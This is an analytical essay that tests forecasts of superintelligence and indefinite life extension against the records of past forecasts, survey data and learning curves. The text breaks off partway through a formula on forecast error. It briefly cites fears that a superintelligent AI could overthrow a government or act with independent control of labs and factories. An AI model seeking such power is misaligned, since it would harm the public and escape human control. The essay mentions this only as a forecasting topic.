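# Testing forecasts of superintelligence and indefinite life extension against social and economic evidence

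## What do these forecasts claim, and what would count as evidence?

A radical forecast is a prediction that a technology will change the basic conditions of human life, such as aging or humans being the most intelligent species on Earth. Two such forecasts have a large following in 2026. One is that medicine will improve so fast that people stop dying of old age. The other is that machines will become far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Both ideas are decades old, but forecasters now give dates that most people alive today can expect to see. It is worth settling what would count as evidence before those dates arrive.

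### An end to death from ageing

The best-known medical forecast comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who expects humanity to reach longevity escape velocity around 2032 (Gefen, 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Ynetnews). At that point, medical progress would add at least as much remaining life expectancy each year as ageing removes. A woman of 70 with fifteen years left would still have at least fifteen left at 71. Kurzweil gave the same date in a 2025 lecture and said the gains will "start" with the people who are most diligent about their health (MIT News, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*).

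Kurzweil forecasts an end to death from ageing, not that anyone will live forever. When the radio host Ira Flatow put that second idea to him in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he answered, "That's not exactly what I'm saying." He pointed out that a 20-year-old can die in an accident tomorrow, and that people could still catch a disease that has no cure. If ageing stopped and a person's risk of dying stayed at one in a thousand every year, that person would live another thousand years on average, but would still die. Even a good argument that immortality is impossible would therefore not count against Kurzweil's forecast.

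Radical life extension, the broader term, means lengthening human life well beyond what preventing and treating individual diseases can achieve. A treatment that slowed ageing and added thirty years to life would qualify, but it would not by itself bring escape velocity, which requires new gains every year.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence means an artificial system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition to halt its development, which similarly describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". People also use the word loosely. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.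 NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no machine can yet drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in twenty hours. Driving is an odd example of intellectual work, but both arguments also rely on a single task, one of AI's best performances for Musk and one of its worst for LeCun. Because the definition covers nearly all intellectual work, one success does not meet it and one failure does not rule it out.

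The latest dated forecasts came out within three weeks of one another that same month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. They mean, roughly, that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is slightly short of superintelligence. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, influenced them most. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

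Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Patel himself expects it by 2030, a view he defends in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discuss whether AI research will enter a runaway feedback loop within about three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil, the sceptic in the conversation, puts it at 10 to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040, fourteen years away.

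The two men disagree mostly about the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in ability at an accelerating rate until human history changes abruptly. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides the claim into three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of AI systems), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in history. He also shows how much the timescale depends on the kind of growth. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, but 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months, and approaches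 infinity at 18 months.

Superintelligence is a level of ability, while the singularity is one route to that level and beyond. Machines could also become superintelligent through decades of ordinary improvement, without an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil uses "singularity" differently, to mean the merging of people with AI by 2045.

### Four claims in one forecast

"Medicine will end death from ageing by 2032" sounds like a single claim. It bundles several together, and most listeners add one more:

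1. It is physically possible.
2. Someone will achieve it.
3. Someone will achieve it by the stated date.
4. It will reach most people.

Physics and biology bear on whether superintelligence and indefinite life extension are possible. A forecast that someone will achieve either one also needs evidence that there is a plausible route and that society will keep trying for as long as the route takes. If the forecast gives a date, it needs evidence about the speed of progress. How many people the technology will reach depends on its price, how it is delivered, whether people want it, and whether it is legal.

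Each of the first three claims builds on the one before, so the probability of success by a given date is the product of three probabilities: that the outcome is possible, that someone ever achieves it if it is possible, and that they achieve it by that date if they ever do. With invented values of 80%, 50% and 10%, the product is 4%. If an experiment then proved that the outcome is possible, the 80% would become 100%, and the dated forecast would rise from 4% to 5%.

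People routinely expect a bigger jump than that, as Kurzweil's interview with Science Friday shows. He says Moderna used simulation to settle on its Covid vaccine in two days, and the AI system AlphaFold 2 worked out the shapes of 200 million proteins. Asked next about living forever, he says that sometime between 2029 and 2035, people will get back a full year of life for each year they live. The examples are impressive, and they show that computers can do parts of medical research much faster than people used to think possible. But they don't show how quickly knowing protein shapes leads to lower death rates among 80-year-olds. Designing the vaccine took two days, but testing it on people took most of 2020. Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones, which would connect his examples to his date. That is a separate forecast, though, and the 2032 date depends heavily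 on it.

Readers make a similar mistake with AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, complains that they took the METR report as evidence for superintelligence, when it is about how far AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt the later step, from AI that is superb at AI research to AI that is superb at everything, because they think it will need data from outside the laboratory that is slow to collect. METR did not study that step. Tadepalli is right, and I think any reader of both documents would agree. This weakens the forecast but doesn't refute it, because Lifland and colleagues have a model of the later step that may be correct.

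A treatment for ageing helps only the people who receive it, whereas a superintelligent system could affect everyone, including people who never use it. Christiano fears that one could overthrow a government. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* proposes as a threshold an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had independent control of resources like labs and factories. An AI could meet that threshold without advancing technology that much, because people might not give it that control.

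The two debates are at different stages. The philosopher Dan Williams is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he concludes that the best sceptical arguments challenge the predicted speed and scale of change, not its direction. The dispute about AI is therefore mainly about when change will come and how far it will go. In the ageing debate, it is still an open question whether anyone will achieve indefinite life extension at all. Most of the work Gefen describes consists of cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research, and much of it is aimed at particular diseases.

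### Pinning a forecast down

Some forecasts are much easier to check than others. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) sort them into four types. Dated outcomes name an event and a time, as Kurzweil does with 2032. Scenarios are conditional, such as the claim that if cheap, copyable human-level AI exists, mass unemployment follows. Plans claim that a particular method will work if someone tries it, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. The fourth type is general statements about the whole field, including claims of impossibility. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan makes a general statement when he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview by Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. His view is hard to score against Kokotajlo's because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong.

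Armstrong and Sotala also sort the methods behind forecasts:

- A causal model derives the outcome from the forces that produce it.
- Trend extrapolation continues a line without explaining it. Their example is Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips.
- A comparison class (they call this "the outside view") groups the case with others and assumes it will go the same way.
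- Philosophical argument tries to show what must or cannot happen.
- Authority rests on the judgement of the forecaster, whether an expert or not.

Most real forecasts mix these. Kurzweil extrapolates the falling price of computation, then places medicine in the same class as computing. Critics mostly attack the second step. His expertise is in computing, so under this scheme he is a non-expert on medicine. Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line predicted a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, while extending the speed-ups that staff report predicted one in mid-2028. The similarity of these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic.

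Once the type and method are clear, Armstrong and Sotala's rule is to reduce the forecast to something checkable without weakening or strengthening it. Their example is the philosopher John Lucas's argument that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain logical sentence about itself. The checkable part is the more modest claim that self-reference will cause trouble for the designers of advanced AI. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), puts the rule in terms of falsifiable statements and offers its tools for use outside AI, so it is fair to apply them to ageing.

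Both kinds of distortion are easy to find. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about how superhuman AI might arrive, and many readers took its title as a firm date. The writers later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their medians were later, meaning they thought superhuman AI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names the Guardian and the Daily Mirror among the papers that had implied more confidence than the forecasters had. Gefen's Ynetnews article errs the other way, suggesting that Kurzweil's 2032 be read "less as a precise prophecy" than as a sign that attitudes to ageing are changing. Read that way, Kurzweil's forecast makes no claim that could turn out to be wrong.

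A fair version of Kurzweil's forecast would be that, by about 2032, medical progress will add at least a year of remaining life expectancy per year for people who take good care of their health. This is weaker than claiming that nobody will die of old age after 2032, but much stronger than claiming that people will live longer. If the gains start with the most diligent, national death rates could stay flat in 2032 and Kurzweil could still say that the gains had begun. A test would therefore have to look at death rates among healthy, well-off older people.

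The AI forecasts pose a different difficulty because they are probabilities. Kokotajlo puts the chance of runaway AI progress within three years at 50%, and Erdil puts it at 15%. If it doesn't happen, the result favours Erdil by a factor of only 1.7, since he gave that outcome 85% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. If it does happen, the result favours Kokotajlo by a factor of 3.3. Waiting for the deadline is therefore a weak test of who understood the situation better, and if Kokotajlo is right about the danger, it may leave too little time to respond. If the companies slow down on purpose, waiting won't test the forecasts at all, because they were conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

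### What costs, rules and money can show

That is a good reason to look at evidence available now. Much of it is social and economic: what a technology costs, who pays for it, which rules it must satisfy, how fast people adopt it, how well institutions such as hospitals and regulators cope with it, and how much research effort each advance takes.

Forecasters already use such evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based their dates partly on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. An earlier document, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has the simplest version, which extrapolates revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy,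 around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this only some weight, because revenue trends change all the time and nobody knows what level of revenue would signal human-level AI. They were right to be careful, because the calculation assumes that growth can continue that far without giving any reason to think so.

Social and economic evidence bears on a forecast's date because the speed of progress depends on how many people work on the problem, how much money they have, and what rules they work under. If a treatment has to pass years of human trials, then any treatment available in 2032 must be in trials soon, so today's trials already provide a partial test of Kurzweil's date, though they provide almost no evidence about 2132. Social and economic evidence bears even more directly on a forecast's claims about reach, since prices and rules determine who gets a treatment.

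A lack of funding, a hostile regulator or an indifferent public is no evidence that ageing cannot be treated or that a machine cannot outthink a human being. Kings paid alchemists for centuries, and neither the money nor its withdrawal had any bearing on whether lead can become gold. Decades of well-funded failure do make it somewhat less likely that a goal is possible, especially if researchers have tried many different approaches.

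## How have past forecasts of radical technology turned out?

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. Muehlhauser (2016) reviews the results in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

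Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which could be read loosely. But their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favor, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, and the argument from the second list is convincing. Their skill is harder to judge, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items.

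The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many uses. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, mining and power generation with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Eight forecasts are limited evidence, but three of the four best were in computing and communications, and two of the four worst involved changing how the human body works.

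### How Ray Kurzweil scored both 86% and 7%

A forecaster's success rate can depend as much on the marking scheme as on the forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit.

Kurzweil's scores differ far more. He has claimed to be right 86% of the time. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, that figure comes from 147 predictions since the 1990s, of which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without the near misses, the score is 78%. Diamandis cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as his source. Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored the version of the list that was online at the time and got 7%.

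The two tallies may not cover exactly the same predictions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 86% and 7%. Most of the gap probably comes from different standards for counting a prediction as correct. If someone predicts that a device will be "in common use" by 2009 and a few million people own one that year, a lenient marker would count the prediction as correct but a strict one wouldn't. Luu says Kurzweil habitually "rounds up" facts in his own favour, and Kurzweil has an obvious interest in a high score. But Luu is one person with firm views about futurists, and a panel like Albright's would be better evidence than either of their tallies.

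Other futurists also scored low. Luu took their names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid hand-picking them. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon had the highest score on the list, at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as having been right, which he admits is a biased way to choose them. Of these, the engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%.

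Caplan's perfect score came mostly from betting against other people's bold claims. Anyone can do well by predicting that next year will look like this one, and such a record is little evidence of whether the forecaster would foresee a real change. To interpret a hit rate, we also need some measure of how surprising the predictions were.

### The moving date for escape velocity

Kurzweil's forecast for longevity escape velocity is easier to check because he has been giving dates for it for 25 years. In a 2001 essay that Luu quotes, he wrote that people were adding "almost a half a year every year" to the human life span and would be adding more than a year every year "within ten years". His deadline was therefore about 2011, and gains in life span did not reach that rate.

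Kurzweil's starting figure for the yearly gain in life expectancy was too high. According to Luu, life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and 0.1 in the longer-lived American groups. The worldwide figure was high largely because countries with many early deaths were catching up. Escape velocity would have to begin among people who already live long, and their gains were about a fifth of Kurzweil's figure. Luu also plotted life expectancy since 1950 and found that growth was roughly linear or slowing, so Kurzweil had no accelerating trend to extend.

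By 2016 Kurzweil's date was 2029. In his 2024 radio interview it was some time between 2029 and 2035, and in 2025 it was 2032, the date he also gave Gefen's readers in July 2026. Luu complained that the date was receding by more than one year per year. That was true up to 2016, as it had slipped 18 years in 15, but since then it has slipped only about three years in ten. The event was thirteen years away in 2016 and is six years away now, so the date is getting closer. Kurzweil will be clearly right or clearly wrong fairly soon, at least if he sticks to a definite group of people to whom the forecast applies.

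The other well-known dates come from the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. He wrote for the BBC in 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would be 82 today, and the word "might" makes the claim nearly impossible to prove wrong. In 2021 he gave a more useful forecast, a 50% chance of escape velocity by 2036. Of all these dates, only Kurzweil's 2011 has passed. One failure is a very small sample, and it counts more against Kurzweil's method than against the goal.

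### Human-level AI, twenty years away

Forecasters have been putting dates on AI for much longer. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a date for machines matching human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made the remaining 33.

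Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. The largest cluster was 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and it included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The database also held 15 predictions whose dates had passed, and these clustered in the same way. One explanation is that a date twenty years away is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold the researcher to the prediction.

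Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and amateurs predicted similar dates for human-level AI, which suggests that the experts weren't using any special knowledge. They called this clustering of dates weak evidence. People often cite the study as proof that experts are no better than amateurs at predicting AI, but human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so nobody could check which dates were accurate.

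It is also now fourteen years old. Someone who followed the habit in 2012 would have named a year between 2028 and 2037, which is close to what many well-informed people expect today. A person who says "twenty years" every year will eventually be right, but we can't tell from the earlier failures when that will happen.

Forecasters' dates for advanced AI have moved earlier. If they had kept saying "twenty years away", the dates would have moved one year later every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two large surveys of AI researchers, in which the median date for machines that beat humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours looked at five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates of when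 artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would arrive, though it judged none of the groups especially reliable.

The survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than for machines that beat humans at every task, although the two sound like nearly the same thing. Part of that gap is reasonable, since companies need time to adopt a technology that works. But Sarma and colleagues add that framing a single definition differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

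Forecasts from large panels still fall inside the old window. In 2023, the survey's forecast of 2047 was 24 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, skilled forecasters and the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In the April and May 2026 results, reported in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, again 24 years away. The test for AGI was demanding. It required a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost.

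People closer to the AI companies now forecast dates outside that window. The blogger jessicata's list of predictions made during 2025 includes a model run, based on the median estimates of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, that predicted a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected one in 2027. The predicted date moved about five years earlier in roughly one year, while Kurzweil's moved later.

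### Since 2022, most forecasters have expected too little from AI

The best-documented recent record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in AI or other dangers to humanity, or "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

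Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so that July. On three other AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3% (mathematics), 7.2% (general knowledge) and 20.1% (reading). The same improvement in language models lifted all four scores, so the outcomes weren't independent, and it is fairer to count the forecasts as one large mistake than as four.

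These forecasters did not underrate technology in general, since they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in AI forecasts made in 2025. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the institute's expert panel, scored his own predictions along with everyone else's.

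| Question | Forecast | What happened | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
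| Share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |
| Cost of renewable hydrogen per kilogram in 2024 | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 (superforecasters), 0.60 (experts) | 0.01 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he still didn't expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. While scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

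Almost all forecasters expected AI to take longer to solve a famous mathematical problem than it apparently did. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that experts on the institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or greatly help to, by 2030. AI appears to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, Todd reports. In November the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, set off the argument between Musk and LeCun that NDTV covered. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a breakthrough that nobody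 can date, though they said its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. They were right that such breakthroughs are hard to predict, and the wide error bars they recommended were needed for early solutions as well as late ones.

Forecasters' upward revisions were not always large enough. In the spring 2026 survey, the panel predicted how long the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model three days before the survey closed.

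Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate than those about test results and company revenue, which both exceeded expectations. Most people expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. None of the settled questions was about superintelligence itself.

### AI forecasts that came too early

Lists of bold individual predictions give almost the opposite impression. Every year jessicata collects AI predictions and grades the old ones, and most of those about 2025 were too optimistic. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would have AGI by the end of the year. Some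 predictions were too pessimistic, including jessicata's own that AI would keep failing at a simple word puzzle.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has an even worse tally, with one of five settled predictions correct. It aims to record the "loudest" forecasts, which are mostly extreme. jessicata warns of a similar bias in her own list, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot from it. Todd found that most people expected too little, which is compatible with both lists because he looked mainly at panels, where everyone answers the same questions, including people who would never have volunteered a prediction. He too found that company leaders were slightly over-optimistic, as what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

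Marking forecasts only as right or wrong also hides how far off they were. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. jessicata correctly marks this false, but a system other than the one he had in mind solved one within a year of his deadline, while the median AI researcher's forecast was off by 28 years.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has received grades that look inconsistent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment that AI Futures Project published in February, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. Todd cites a later estimate from the same group of 70 to 90%. The *AI 2027 Tracker* rates 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, which is 51%. That share rises to 61% without the nine predictions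 that nobody can test yet, and falls to 26% if only confirmed predictions count. The pace is the most useful of these measures for estimating a date. At 65% of the intended speed, a scenario meant to run from spring 2025 to the end of 2027 would finish in the middle of 2029.

Even the month in which a forecast is graded can change the result. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay roughly projected $100 billion in annual AI revenue, and *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, rates that projection as far behind schedule. The scorecard relied on spring reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $45 billion combined. By July, on Todd's figures, the two companies had reached $100 billion.

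### Scoring a sceptic

Sceptics make predictions too, though usually less openly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, predicted that no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025, and jessicata marks that prediction correct. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Todd recounts that Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but that progress of the kind Schmidt described arrived in 2026.

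In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more detailed case, which can now be checked against what happened. He accused believers in the singularity of extrapolating every trend without asking what produced it. His main example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by brain signals alone, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. If that trend continued, the argument went, people would be able to send brain signals to computers as fast as they speak by 2020. Nordmann thought this absurd because sending the bits took intense concentration, and he expected that to remain the limit until scientists knew far more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

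He was right about the date. In 2021, researchers at Stanford reported that a paralysed man had produced 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand. In 2023, three years after the deadline, two American teams reported much faster implants for women who could no longer speak intelligibly. One reached 62 words a minute and the other 78, so the best links were about half as fast as conversation, which runs at about 150 words a minute. Both systems also got around a quarter of the words wrong when they used a large vocabulary.

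Later figures are evidence against the idea that the trend meant nothing. At Nordmann's rate of eight bits per letter, speech comes to roughly 6,000 bits a minute. If the speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would have passed that level in 2013. Adding 38 bits a minute every four years would have brought it to only about 200 by 2023. The actual speed in 2023 was around 3,100 bits a minute, far below the exponential projection but about fifteen times the linear one.

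Nordmann's reason for expecting a limit has held up only partly. The 2023 implants pick up the signals the brain sends when a person tries to speak, so the user attempts to talk instead of concentrating on one letter at a time. Engineers got around the obstacle without first learning how thoughts correspond to brain activity. Nordmann can fairly reply that decoding attempted speech is still not reading thoughts, which is what the grander predictions required.

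He did worse on medicine, writing that illness and death from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", even in rich countries. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer had by then fallen by nearly a fifth from its 1991 peak, and the stroke death rate fell by about a third between 1998 and 2008. His claim holds for cancer if it refers to the number of deaths, which stayed roughly level each year because the population was growing and ageing, but it fails for stroke on either measure. He missed this slow, steady progress, while Kurzweil saw much the same progress and expected it to accelerate sharply soon.

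### How far to discount a forecast

Kahn and Wiener were at least 83% sure of forecasts that came true 45% of the time. As a rough rule, that supports halving the confidence of very confident forecasts about technology thirty years away. It doesn't support a similar cut for forecasts of next year's AI test scores, which since 2022 have been too low more often than too high.

A forecaster's poor record is a reason to ignore the forecast, but not to believe the opposite. In 2001 and again in 2016, Kurzweil announced that longevity escape velocity was near. If he would make this claim whether or not it was true, then his making it in 2026 is no evidence either way, and the probability should be based only on the biology and the mortality figures.

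Being right about the near future also doesn't show that someone is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. Hadshar points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or long periods. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists. Their inaccurate forecasts of AI test results are a good reason to distrust that 1%, but don't show what the probability should be instead.

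Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a rule. Even so, a forecaster who departs from a well-measured trend, in either direction, should have a specific reason.

Success in forecasting computers does not carry over to medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a 2026 interview in which he said that about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval, so he had been broadly right about the technology. He was wrong about hospitals, which responded to cheaper readings by ordering more scans. He was also wrong about the job, because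 he based his picture of it on one former student who disliked people and only read scans.

Kurzweil's forecast for ageing also relies on progress in computing leading to progress in medicine, but it requires a much bigger leap. In his best argument, Nordmann wrote that chips that take many more measurements from a drop of blood are a real achievement, but that doctors already had more measurements than they could use, and that further benefit depended on slower sciences such as physiology.

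Forecasters of ageing also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes than AI forecasters do. Armstrong and Sotala list quick feedback among the conditions under which experts judge well, and in 2012 AI forecasters had almost none. AI forecasters now get new test results every few weeks, and Todd had found and corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025. Someone who predicts that a drug will help 80-year-olds live longer has to wait years to find out whether it does.

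## What can learning curves tell us?

A learning curve is a regular fall in a technology's cost, or rise in its performance, as time passes or output accumulates. The trend-extending rule that individual forecasters failed to beat in 2022 can also be applied to these curves, and many radical forecasts amount to doing so. Researchers have tested how well this works on dozens of ordinary products, from transistors to beer, and their results give a fair idea of how much to trust it elsewhere.

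### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year. He later changed this to every two years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* puts the life of Moore's law at more than 50 years, which it owed partly to chip makers treating it as a target and hiring ever more researchers to meet it. Economists now use the name for any technology whose cost changes by a steady percentage each year:

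cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

The drift, μ, is negative when the cost is falling. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5% a year and halves in about seven years.

Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. It ties cost to experience instead of time:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the output, the cost falls to 11% of its starting value.

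The two laws usually give the same answer because when cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with output also falls steadily with time. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the laws on 51 products. The forecasts from Wright's law had the big advantage of using each product's actual future production, but they were still only slightly better. When one law was badly wrong about a product, the other was usually wrong in the same direction.

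The choice matters more for policy. If making more of something causes its cost to fall, a government can lower the cost by placing large orders. But a falling price also leads people to buy more, which would produce the same curve, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established which causes which. They also warn that their products come from published studies of learning curves, so the sample probably favours technologies that have good ones.

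### How wide the error bars should be

In Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, the question is how far wrong a forecaster who extended Moore's law would have been. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the drift plus a random shock, and the shocks never cancel out by design, so a technology that has had a bad year starts the next one from a worse position. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

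K² × (τ + τ²/m)

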